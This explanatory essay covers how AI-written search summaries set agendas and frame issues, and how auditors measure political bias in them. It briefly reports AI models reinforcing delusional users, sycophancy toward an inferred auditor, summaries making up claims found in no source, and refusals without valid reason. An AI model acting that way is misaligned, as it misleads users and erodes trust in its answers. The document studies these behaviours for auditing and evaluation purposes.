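# How AI-written summaries set agendas and frame issues, and how to measure the effect on public belief

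## Agenda-setting, framing and how an AI summary is made

An answer engine uses a language model to write a reply to a question, usually after searching the web, whereas an older search engine returns a list of links. Examples include Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries on some of its results pages), ChatGPT and Perplexity. Two ideas from media research help describe how these replies may affect public belief. Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and the reader leans towards a particular interpretation. Researchers developed both ideas for older media such as newspapers and television, and both effects can occur without any false statements.

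Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone searching "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". One accurate answer could start with selective herbicides, which kill broad-leaved weeds and spare the grass, then cover when to spray and end with a line about mowing. Another could start with the grass, explaining that weeds spread where turf is thin, and recommend mowing higher, seeding bare patches and digging out the remaining weeds, with herbicide as a fallback. Both would pass a fact-check, but the first would leave readers thinking they have a pest and need to buy a product, while the second would leave them thinking they have neglected the lawn and need to spend a season restoring it. People also ask these systems about immigration, vaccines and ballot measures, where the choice of what to put first and what to leave out matters more.

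The two lawn answers differ in selection, omission and wording. Selection is the choice of which facts, sources and viewpoints to include, how much space to give each and how early to place it. Omission is leaving out relevant material that the sources contain, which can slant a text even when every sentence in it is true. Wording is how the included material is phrased, for example "chemicals" or "herbicides", "may harm" or "harms". Omission is in a sense part of selection, but it helps to treat it separately because finding it requires comparing the answer with something else, while anyone can count what an answer contains.

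### Agenda-setting and priming

Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that most people know public affairs only through the pictures the press supplies. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested a version of that claim during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, then coded how prominently the newspapers, news magazines and network broadcasts available in the town had covered the same issues. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' judgments was +.967, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In their 1972 article, they argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information about it and from its position.

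Such a high figure should be read with caution, because it compares a handful of issues in one town at one time. It also pools the voters, so it cannot show that any individual took priorities from the press. Nor can it show the direction of influence, since editors may follow the public's worries. Later results vary more. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 studies and reports that the vast majority of the correlations are +.50 or higher. In Pamplona, the correlation between residents' concerns and coverage in the city's main daily was +.90, while in a mayoral election in Machida, near Tokyo, the correlation was only +.39. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) call the evidence mixed but on the whole positive, and strongest for issues that do not directly affect most people's lives, such as foreign policy.

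Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, tested the direction of influence by editing the news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch newscasts over four days. Viewers believed each was the previous evening's network newscast, but the researchers had spliced in real stories from an archive. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, 18 minutes in all, about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw newscasts with no defence stories. Defence rose from sixth to second place among eight national problems in the group that saw the stories and held its place in the other. In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second and defence from sixth to fourth. Inflation did not move, which the researchers attributed to viewers already rating its importance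 at 18.5 out of 20.

The same experiments produced evidence of priming, a change in the standards by which people judge a leader. In the second experiment, participants' ratings of President Carter's handling of defence and of his overall performance correlated at .88 among viewers of the defence stories, against .53 among viewers whose newscasts neglected defence. In the first experiment the figures were .59 and .38. But ratings of Carter's competence showed the opposite pattern in the first experiment (.03 with the defence stories, .58 without), and with about 15 people in each group, correlations can vary widely by chance. The researchers also randomised whole viewing sessions rather than individuals, so each condition rests on a few sessions. Iyengar and Kinder's later, larger series of experiments provides better support. According to McCombs's summary, heavy coverage of any of five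 issues increased that issue's weight in opinions of the president, whether or not the stories implied that he was responsible for it.

Iyengar and colleagues found no significant link between the number of stories a viewer could recall and the change in that viewer's priorities. A reader's failure to remember an AI summary would therefore be weak evidence that it had no effect. The more objections a viewer listed to the stories, the less that viewer's priorities changed (a correlation of −.40 across the second experiment), and the people who objected were mostly those who already knew a lot about politics.

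The second level of agenda-setting concerns which attributes of an issue or candidate the coverage emphasizes and which it passes over. McCombs reports that when voters in Navarra described the three main party leaders in Spain's 1996 election, their descriptions had a median correlation of +.70 with those in local newspapers and +.81 with those in national newspapers. For a plan to dig a large lake in central Indiana, the correlation between local coverage and people's picture of the project was +.71 across six aspects. The two lawn answers have a similar role, because the person asking has already chosen the subject and the answer only supplies its attributes.

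### Framing, by equivalence and by emphasis

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to give a loosely used term a single definition. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Salience means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience, and a writer can raise it through placement, repetition or familiar symbols. The herbicide answer and the turf answer differ on at least the problem, the cause and the remedy. Entman adds that the explanations and remedies a text omits may guide an audience as much as those it includes. Salience also depends on the reader's existing ideas, so finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

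Psychologists use "framing" in a narrower sense. The standard example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease will probably kill 600 people. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 per cent chose A and 28 per cent chose B. Other respondents read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people will die. Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. C is the same as A, D is the same as B, and all four save 200 people on average, but only 22 per cent of this second group chose C, while 78 per cent chose D.

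That is equivalence framing. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes it from emphasis framing, which stresses different true considerations about one issue, such as the moral and the economic consequences of homelessness. Entman cites a political example in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

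Researchers disagree about whether to study equivalence framing or emphasis framing. Critics of emphasis framing object that its two versions contain different information, so an experiment cannot show whether the frame or the information influenced people, and the effect is hard to distinguish from agenda-setting and priming. Defenders reply that politicians and journalists rarely restate one fact in two equivalent ways but constantly choose which considerations to stress. About nine in ten frames in experiments on political communication are emphasis frames, according to a count that Brugman cites from an earlier review. An answer engine can use both kinds. It may use equivalence framing by turning "two-thirds in favour" into "one-third against", but emphasis framing is bound to be more common because the engine condenses several pages into a few sentences. The critics' objection also applies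 to experiments that test summaries on readers, since two summaries that differ in emphasis also differ in content.

### From question to summary

Selection begins with the decision whether to produce a summary at all. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews are for searches where they add something beyond the ordinary results. In a separate explainer, Google says it limits them for "data voids", which are uncommon or nonsensical searches for which the web has little good material. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information.

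The user's wording comes next, and it can introduce a frame. Voitl and Roth (2026), in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*, note that people often leave out details or treat a contested premise as settled, and get a narrow answer as a result. The system may also add context. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, it can turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan ones.

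Then the model writes searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, Google's guide gives the examples of a search for the best herbicides, another for ways to remove weeds "without chemicals" and another for ways to prevent them. Together these cover both of the answers sketched above, but without the second search, chemical-free advice would appear only by chance. None of the searches covers whether clover and dandelions are worth keeping for the bees, which would bring in the view that the lawn has no problem to fix. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about new drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after processing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which narrows a question about a class of drugs to one candidate. Writing searches therefore involves selection and omission. The wording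 of the searches also matters, in so far as "herbicides" and "chemicals" bring back different pages.

The next stage is retrieval, in which wording plays little part. Google fetches pages through its core ranking systems, so any tilt in the ranking can pass into the summary. OpenAI sometimes sends the searches to outside providers, and it tells site owners only that ranking uses multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information. Google also requires a page to be in its index and the site to be included in its generative features. OpenAI asks sites to admit its crawler, so a newspaper that blocks the crawler may be missing from an answer for reasons unrelated to its reporting.

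The system picks pieces of information from the retrieved pages. This step probably leaves the most room for selection and omission, and outsiders can see little of it because the answer shows some links but no full list of what the system fetched and dropped.

When a model composes a summary, it merges passages by different authors into new sentences. In doing so it can drop a qualification, swap a neutral verb for a loaded one or join two claims that no source joined. The summary can therefore contain claims found in none of its sources. In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary ruling that Google was liable for false statements in AI Overviews. Voitl and Roth report that the court found the feature had generated "independent, new, and substantial statements" from a misreading of material on the web. The model also sets the order of the facts as it composes. On Entman's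 account, placement alone raises salience, so the fact in the opening sentence gains weight even if nothing else changes.

Google's models look for more supporting pages while writing an answer, to show a wider range of links. A link beside a sentence therefore doesn't prove that the sentence came from that page. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. The choice of links is another point of selection, because it determines which outlets get credit and the chance of a visit.

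### What changes from a newspaper or a list of links

A ranked list of search results also selects and orders, but it shows competing headlines in their authors' words and leaves the reader to combine them. An answer engine combines the sources into a single account. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026), a notice of research at Queensland University of Technology, describes the search engine's gatekeeping as "increasingly generative, rather than indexical", meaning that the engine increasingly writes answers where it used to link to sources.

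The text of AI summaries also varies. Location and saved memories can alter ChatGPT's searches, and Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announces that AI Overviews will mark links from outlets a user has already chosen. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises people to ask several versions of a question when they check a response. The Chapel Hill method relied on people in a town reading roughly the same news, so researchers could rank the issues in it once and compare the ranking with the town's opinions. Because answer engines have no single agenda to rank, researchers have to sample a range of answers.

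An AI summary also has no visible editor. Any slant in it need not be deliberate. McCombs uses "agenda" as a descriptive word for the outcome of countless small decisions by journalists, and Iyengar and colleagues thought newsroom routine and commercial pressure left little room for political motives. Ranking systems and language models can also produce a slant that nobody intended. But newspaper readers can at least learn whose paper they are reading. In a Taipei mayoral election, voters' images of the candidates matched those in the newspapers but showed no significant match with those on television. McCombs attributes this to voters knowing that the government and ruling party controlled the stations. People may not distrust chatbots in the same way. Voitl and Roth cite a small study by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation in which many respondents worried about political bias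 in traditional news and regarded chatbots as neutral.

Some of the older findings may therefore not apply well to AI summaries. First-level agenda-setting relied on people encountering topics they had not asked for, as the New Haven viewers did with defence. Users of answer engines usually choose the topic, so this effect should come mainly from open questions, such as what the big issues in an election are. For other questions, the attributes a summary emphasises should matter more. News also repeats its cues day after day, while many summaries are read only once. The New Haven viewers watched newscasts for four days, and researchers measured the effects 24 hours after the last one.

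Other evidence points to stronger effects. McCombs finds that agenda-setting is strongest among people with a high need for orientation, meaning that a topic is relevant to them and they are uncertain about it. The correlation between their agenda and that of newspapers is +.68, compared with +.29 among people with little need for orientation. Someone who types a question probably has a high need for orientation.

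Equivalence framing seems the most likely to carry over to AI summaries, because it depends only on wording. But Brugman describes work by Sher and McKenzie showing that logically equivalent phrasings can still convey different information, since a speaker who says "two-thirds support it" hints at being in favour. Readers who believe a machine is neutral might miss the hint, or they might take the phrasing as plain fact. Experiments with AI summaries are needed to find out which.

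## Choosing what to compare a summary with

Anyone who calls a summary slanted is comparing it with a baseline, meaning another text or a standard that they think it should have matched. A different baseline can lead to a different judgment of the same summary.

Suppose a town is voting on whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 mph. A resident asks an answer engine whether to vote for the measure, and it replies: "Supporters say slower traffic would mean fewer serious injuries, especially among children. Opponents say the change would lengthen journeys and cost the town $400,000 in signs." The engine drew on five pages. A taxi firm, two shopkeepers and a residents' group wrote four of them, all against the measure, and a parents' association wrote the fifth.

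Each of three comparisons gives a different verdict on the summary, and all three verdicts are correct. Compared with those sources, the summary leans towards a yes vote, because supporters wrote one page in five but got half the answer, including its opening. Compared with the engine's answer to the opposite question, it is neutral, because a resident who asks whether to vote against the measure gets the same two sentences. Suppose that road-safety researchers have also reviewed the evidence and found that new signs alone slow drivers by only about 1 mph, and that most of the drop in injuries happens on streets that also have speed humps. Compared with that review, the summary is incomplete, because it omits the finding that matters most to whether the measure would work.

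### What each baseline detects and hides

An engine's own sources are the easiest baseline to defend, because the engine chose them. Comparing a summary with them reveals dropped qualifications, claims that no source made, and minority views that take up half the answer. It does not reveal a poor choice of pages, so a faithful summary of five pages by taxi firms would pass. Outsiders also cannot see every page the engine fetched.

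The ordinary search results for the same question show what a searcher would have seen without the summary, so an auditor can use them to find outlets and viewpoints that the summary leaves out. But AI Overviews rely on the same ranking. If that ranking favours opponents of the speed limit, the list and the summary will probably both favour them, and comparing the two will not reveal the bias. The auditor also has to decide how much weight to give the tenth result relative to the first.

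Wikipedia is simpler to compare with because it has one article per topic, and its editors aim to give viewpoints space in proportion to their weight in reliable sources. At least one experiment on how AI summaries of history affect readers has used it as the comparison text. Comparing a summary with an article can show what the summary leaves out, but it won't show the article's own gaps. Wikipedia also has little on some local topics, such as a small town's ballot measure. Language models learn from Wikipedia, so close agreement may only mean that a summary has copied the article's emphasis.

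Expert consensus can catch a summary that is faithful to poor sources, as the road-safety review did. This comparison works only where experts have studied a question and mostly agree, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. Researchers can estimate how many injuries a lower speed limit would prevent, but their expertise can't settle how much extra driving time a town should accept to prevent one.

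An auditor can compare a summary with opinion polls, which measure the spread of views in a population. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares the leanings of language models with polls. Its developers found that certain models often express the dominant view of some groups and underrepresent others. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that the gaps were larger for some groups, including older and widowed Americans. A poll can show whose views are missing, but a summary that matched a misinformed public would score perfectly. The result also depends on which country's public the auditor chooses.

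A related method is to ask readers whether they see a slant. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. They also found that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. Perceived slant is a good guide to trust but a weaker guide to what the text says, because readers may also call an accurate answer slanted if they dislike it.

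Comparing an engine's answer with its answer to the opposite question requires no outside text, so it suits automated testing. Pairs of questions that differ only in the side they take show when an engine writes a fuller case for one side or produces no case for the other. They miss whatever the two answers have in common. If both residents had received answers that covered only injured children, the comparison would have shown no difference.

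### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the standard that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". An AI judge, which is a language model used in place of a human coder, rates the answers and makes errors of its own. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

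The judge looks at five axes. User invalidation means dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes. User escalation means amplifying the stance in the question. Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Political refusal means refusing to answer without a valid reason. The fifth axis, asymmetric coverage, is the closest to selection and omission. It means stressing one perspective or leaving others out when several viewpoints are legitimate and the user has not asked for a single side.

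OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, then used them to develop the scoring instructions and check the judge. The baseline is therefore the company's own idea of a good answer, and even the reference answers do not score zero.

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than the earlier o3 and GPT-4o, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal ones had the largest effect. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common forms of bias. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses, including those on non-political subjects such as recipes and code, showed signs of political bias. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports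 that about 5.75 per cent of US conversations in its Claude app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share on ChatGPT is similar, at most about one answer in 600 on such subjects showed signs of bias.

OpenAI excluded behaviour tied to web search, because that involves separate systems for retrieving and choosing sources. A good score is therefore little evidence of how an answer engine selects its material.

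Anthropic tests for political bias by comparing a model's answers with each other. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and describe each side in words that side would recognise. These norms do not bind developers who build their own products on Claude. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from current US politics. Some prompts ask for a persuasive essay, some for the research behind a position and some for a funny story with a political point.

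For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether one answer is better or both are similarly helpful. According to the technical notes, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The judge also assesses how far each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused. In November 2025 the even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4.

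Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, more often than any other model. Two equally one-sided essays count as balanced, so a model can be even-handed across a pair of answers while most of its answers present one side. That is reasonable when the user has asked for an essay, but someone who asks an answer engine a leading question reads only one answer of the pair.

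Claude's even-handedness scores have since risen. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3 per cent, against 94.9 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5, both tested without the standing instructions that the Claude app adds. The refusal rate fell from 5.1 per cent to 2.1 per cent. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, which people do not usually make to an answer engine.

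The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run site, reports that in October Anthropic gave its 5.5 models a score of 99 per cent for even-handedness. The Anthropic pages that the site checked did not give the number of pairs, the judge or a margin of error. In the site's own test of 36 pairs, judges from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36. With so few pairs, the confidence intervals ran from 82 to 100 per cent, so the test could not distinguish a score of 99 from one of 90.

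The headline score also doesn't show which side the uneven pairs favoured. At 95 per cent, about 70 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven. The score would be the same whether the better answers in those pairs were split between left and right, which would look like noise, or nearly all favoured one side, which would be a slant. A small tilt in every pair would not affect the score if the judge still found the answers similar.

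The judge is fairly reliable. GPT-5, grading a subsample, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of pairs, and human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85 per cent. But most pairs are even-handed, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. The judges differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

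Anthropic published its prompts and scoring instructions, so others can repeat the test or train on similar material. For *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers wrote 3,240 new pairs in the same categories and used them to try to make a model more even-handed. A high score after such training is weaker evidence of how a model handles other kinds of questions.

### Balance and accuracy

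Anthropic and OpenAI both present neutrality as something they owe their users. Anthropic argues that a model that argues more persuasively for one side, or refuses to engage with some arguments, fails to respect people's independence and doesn't help them form their own judgments. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is only useful for learning if people trust it to be objective. The case for neutrality gets stronger as more people use AI for news. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 per cent of Americans said they did so at least occasionally, and it is reasonable to object to a few companies deciding which party's case gets more space. The companies also have political reasons to be neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

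Critics reply that equal space misleads readers when the evidence is lopsided. If nearly every study reaches the same conclusion, a summary that gives each side one sentence makes the question look open. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality benefits the public, because in their view echo chambers and misinformation are more pervasive in right-aligned political discourse. If they are right, an engine that treated both sides' claims alike would pass on more false claims from the right.

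The companies' written norms already allow for part of this. Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. It is harder to agree on who decides that a question is settled, and a paired test can mark a model down for getting the evidence right. Anthropic's judge checks whether both answers offer evidence of similar strength. If plenty of research supports one position and almost none supports its opposite, a model that reported this accurately would give one strong answer and one thin one when asked for the research behind each, and the judge might well mark the pair as uneven.

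Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truthfulness shifts a model's political lean. Earlier work had found that language models tend to move left when developers fine-tune them, but fine-tuning can mix training for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. To isolate truthfulness, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so influence what it learns to say. They trained reward models of three sizes on each of four sets of true and false statements, making 12 combinations. The sets covered everyday facts, science, facts from Wikipedia and questions designed to elicit falsehoods. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

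In 11 of the 12 cases the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. Political content in the training data does not explain this, because the researchers had found very little of it and removed what they found. They also checked for stylistic differences, such as whether false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negatives. A simple model that learned only from short runs of words showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets but no clear relation on the others. The cause is still unknown.

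The study did not test whether removing the lean makes a model less truthful, although Metaxa and Engler take the result as a sign that making models "unbiased" could do so. The pattern across topics also does not fit well with the idea that the models were simply following the evidence. Adding up the paper's regression coefficients gives a lean to the left of about 0.07 points of reward on climate change, where the scientific consensus is strong, but 0.23 on labour unions. On the death penalty the lean is 0.15 to the right. Fulay and colleagues warn that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, and that an AI model wrote the political statements. They studied only reward models, and the largest they trained for truthfulness had 6.9 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

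A little evidence suggests that even-handedness and accuracy are compatible. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 scored 3.4 points higher than Mythos 5 on even-handedness, while its net accuracy on factual questions stayed within the margin of error. But the gain came from funny stories and persuasive pieces, where facts matter less.

An auditor can avoid part of the dispute by choosing a baseline for each claim instead of one for the whole summary. In the speed-limit answer, the effect on injuries and the price of the signs are matters of evidence, so the researchers' review and the town's budget are the right baselines. Whether safer streets justify longer journeys is a matter of values, and paired questions or polls can show whether the answer treats one side unfairly. Some claims are hard to classify. Fulay and colleagues point out that a factual issue can become politicised, as climate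 change has, and an auditor who then starts treating it as a matter of opinion will pass summaries that would previously have failed.

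## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

An audit with a sound baseline can still mislead if it uses questions that few people ask or answers that few people see. Outsiders have no full record of what people type into answer engines, so auditors use search logs, lists of trending searches, questions from experts, or templates that a program fills in as substitutes.

### Where the questions come from

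Search logs come closest to ordinary use, because people typed the questions for their own reasons. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) began with a public log of 10.4 million distinct Bing searches and ended up auditing 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. The log's publishers had removed rare searches to protect privacy, so it would probably contain nothing about one town's vote on a 20 mph limit. They had also removed offensive searches, which perhaps included some of the most loaded wording. The log also dates from 2020 or earlier, when people were searching for links, and people may write longer questions to a chatbot.

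Auditors also filter the real questions they obtain. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, started with 1,325 questions from users in 136 countries and kept 432, all on US politics or health. The researchers excluded questions about other regions because they did not claim the expertise to judge the sources.

Lists of trending searches are current and free, but they capture sudden interest and miss what people ask every day. According to Hu and colleagues, searches about pregnancy and baby care appear in only 0.05 per cent of the episodes in an archive of Google trends.

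The share of searches that return an AI Overview can depend heavily on which searches an auditor chooses. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7 per cent. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports 8.1 per cent for an earlier set of trending searches, with a higher rate for topics that had been trending for more than five days (12.7 per cent) than for newer ones (4.8 per cent). Hu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 84 per cent of their searches, and much of the gap is probably because they used full questions. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 64.7 per cent of searches phrased as questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 9.5 per cent of other searches, which implies that only about one trending search in thirteen was a question. Politically sensitive topics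 also produced fewer AI Overviews, so an auditor who samples political searches from trends will collect few summaries to analyse.

Experts can write the questions that matter in an election before anyone has searched for them. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), researchers wrote short questions for search engines and longer, conversational ones for chatbots, and used bots to submit them in the days before elections. The weakness of this method is that researchers have to guess what voters would ask. A political scientist might ask for the main arguments for and against a 20 mph limit, while a resident might type "20 mph signs waste of money".

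Ready-made questionnaires can be politically unbalanced. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) count 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones among the 62 in the Political Compass Test, a quiz that many audits use. A respondent who tends to agree with any statement will therefore score slightly to the right. Language models usually score to the left on this test, so the imbalance makes that result more convincing.

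A template changes one element, such as the candidate's name in a question about tax, and keeps the rest of the wording fixed so that it can't cause differences between the answers. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a project that collected over 16 million answers in 2024 with more than 12,000 constructed prompts. But few people phrase their questions like a template, and a template may produce as many questions about a minor candidate as about the front-runner.

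Some auditors mix these sources. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) combined logged Bing searches, related questions suggested by Google, the top 100 Google trends on one day, and questions that GPT-4o wrote about recent regulatory actions. A mixture shows whether a finding holds across sources, but an average over it means little unless its proportions match real use. The researchers left out conversational questions, which may be the kind chatbots receive most often, because they wanted to compare AI answers with ordinary search results. Using GPT-4o's questions is also a problem because the test of other models then depends partly on the kinds of questions GPT-4o tends to write.

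### How a question can carry a frame

"How many injuries would a 20 mph limit prevent?" and "How much would the 20 mph signs cost?" both sound neutral, but they frame the vote around safety and money respectively, so even a fair engine would give answers with different emphases. An auditor who asked only the injury question might report that the engine favours the limit. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier audits in which a model's measured political lean changed with the wording of the prompt and the framing of news, and notes that many audits still use a single prompt.

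Researchers disagree about how closely answers follow the tone of a question. Hu and colleagues compared positive, neutral and negative wordings, such as whether a food is "safe" or "unsafe" in pregnancy, while holding the topic and question type constant. They found no evidence that the tone of AI Overviews matched the tone of the question. Two earlier studies of AI search engines had reported this effect, but Hu and colleagues object that one did not test for it specifically and the other did not control for topic and question type. Their own result may not extend to politics, where fewer questions have a medical answer. In OpenAI's test, emotionally charged political questions produced more bias than neutral ones. It is safer to ask each question in several wordings and report how much the answers vary.

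### Four difficulties in collecting answers

Metaxa and Engler describe four features that make language models hard to study. One is that their answers are dynamic. They vary by chance from one attempt to the next, and they also change when the web pages they draw on, the model or its standing instructions change. Companies don't always announce those changes. Another is that the answers are ephemeral. An AI Overview disappears when the user closes the page, and if nobody asked an engine a question last month, nobody can find out now what answer it would have given. Researchers studying an election therefore have to record answers during the campaign. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, from MIT News, describes an MIT-led project that was doing this before the 2026 midterms.

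Two products advertised as using the same model can also answer differently, because filters can alter or refuse a question before it reaches the model, and a phone may run a smaller model than a data centre does. Finally, products personalise their answers. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, and Google, Perplexity, Anthropic and others followed with features that carry a user's details and preferences from one conversation to the next.

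### Developer interface, scripted browser or volunteers' accounts

The easiest way to collect answers is through the developer interface, or API, where a program sends questions straight to a model. It is fast and lets the auditor fix the settings, but it leaves out much of the surrounding product and the user's history.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how much it matters whether replies are collected from the chat website or the developer interface. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using the same 14 opening prompts for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on both. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. OpenAI's documentation presents the developer versions as a way to evaluate the chat models, so the two should have matched. Research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion,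 and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as on the website. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was much smaller and reversed, so an auditor can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. The sample was small, the two human graders agreed only moderately, and the conversations were not about elections or search.

The study also shows that answers can change over time. Sam Paech, a co-author, had tested ChatGPT-5 through the developer interface in mid-August 2025 for a benchmark called SpiralBench and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts and model name in early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin.

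*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) included web search, which makes its results more relevant to answer engines. The researchers put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to ChatGPT's website and to the developer interface, three times under each condition. On the bias questions with search switched on, two answers from the developer interface disagreed 12.8 per cent of the time, two from the website 14.3 per cent, and one from each 16.3 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary variation between runs, and changing the interface added a modest amount. The sources differed far more. Of all the pages the two versions cited for a question, on average only 4 per cent were cited by both, though some of that gap may also be chance, since repeated runs can cite different pages.

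*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, also reports that developer interfaces and consumer products differ in which sites they show and whether they show any. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) used network traffic from the researchers' own ChatGPT sessions to study how the product rewrote questions and which pages it retrieved. It found that OpenAI's developer interface only partly reproduced the ChatGPT website's sources, and matched whole sites better than exact pages. An auditor can therefore use the developer interface to estimate roughly which outlets ChatGPT favours, but not to establish which articles users saw.

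Auditors have tried to make the developer interface behave like the product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine sets of test questions. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface. For five of the systems, the researchers then added publicly circulating copies of the products' hidden instructions. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Those copies may be incomplete or out of date, and the companies do not confirm that both interfaces use the same version of a model. Newer models also differ between interfaces. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports less hostile answers through the developer interface when seven models, including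 one from the GPT-6 family, were given psychological questionnaires.

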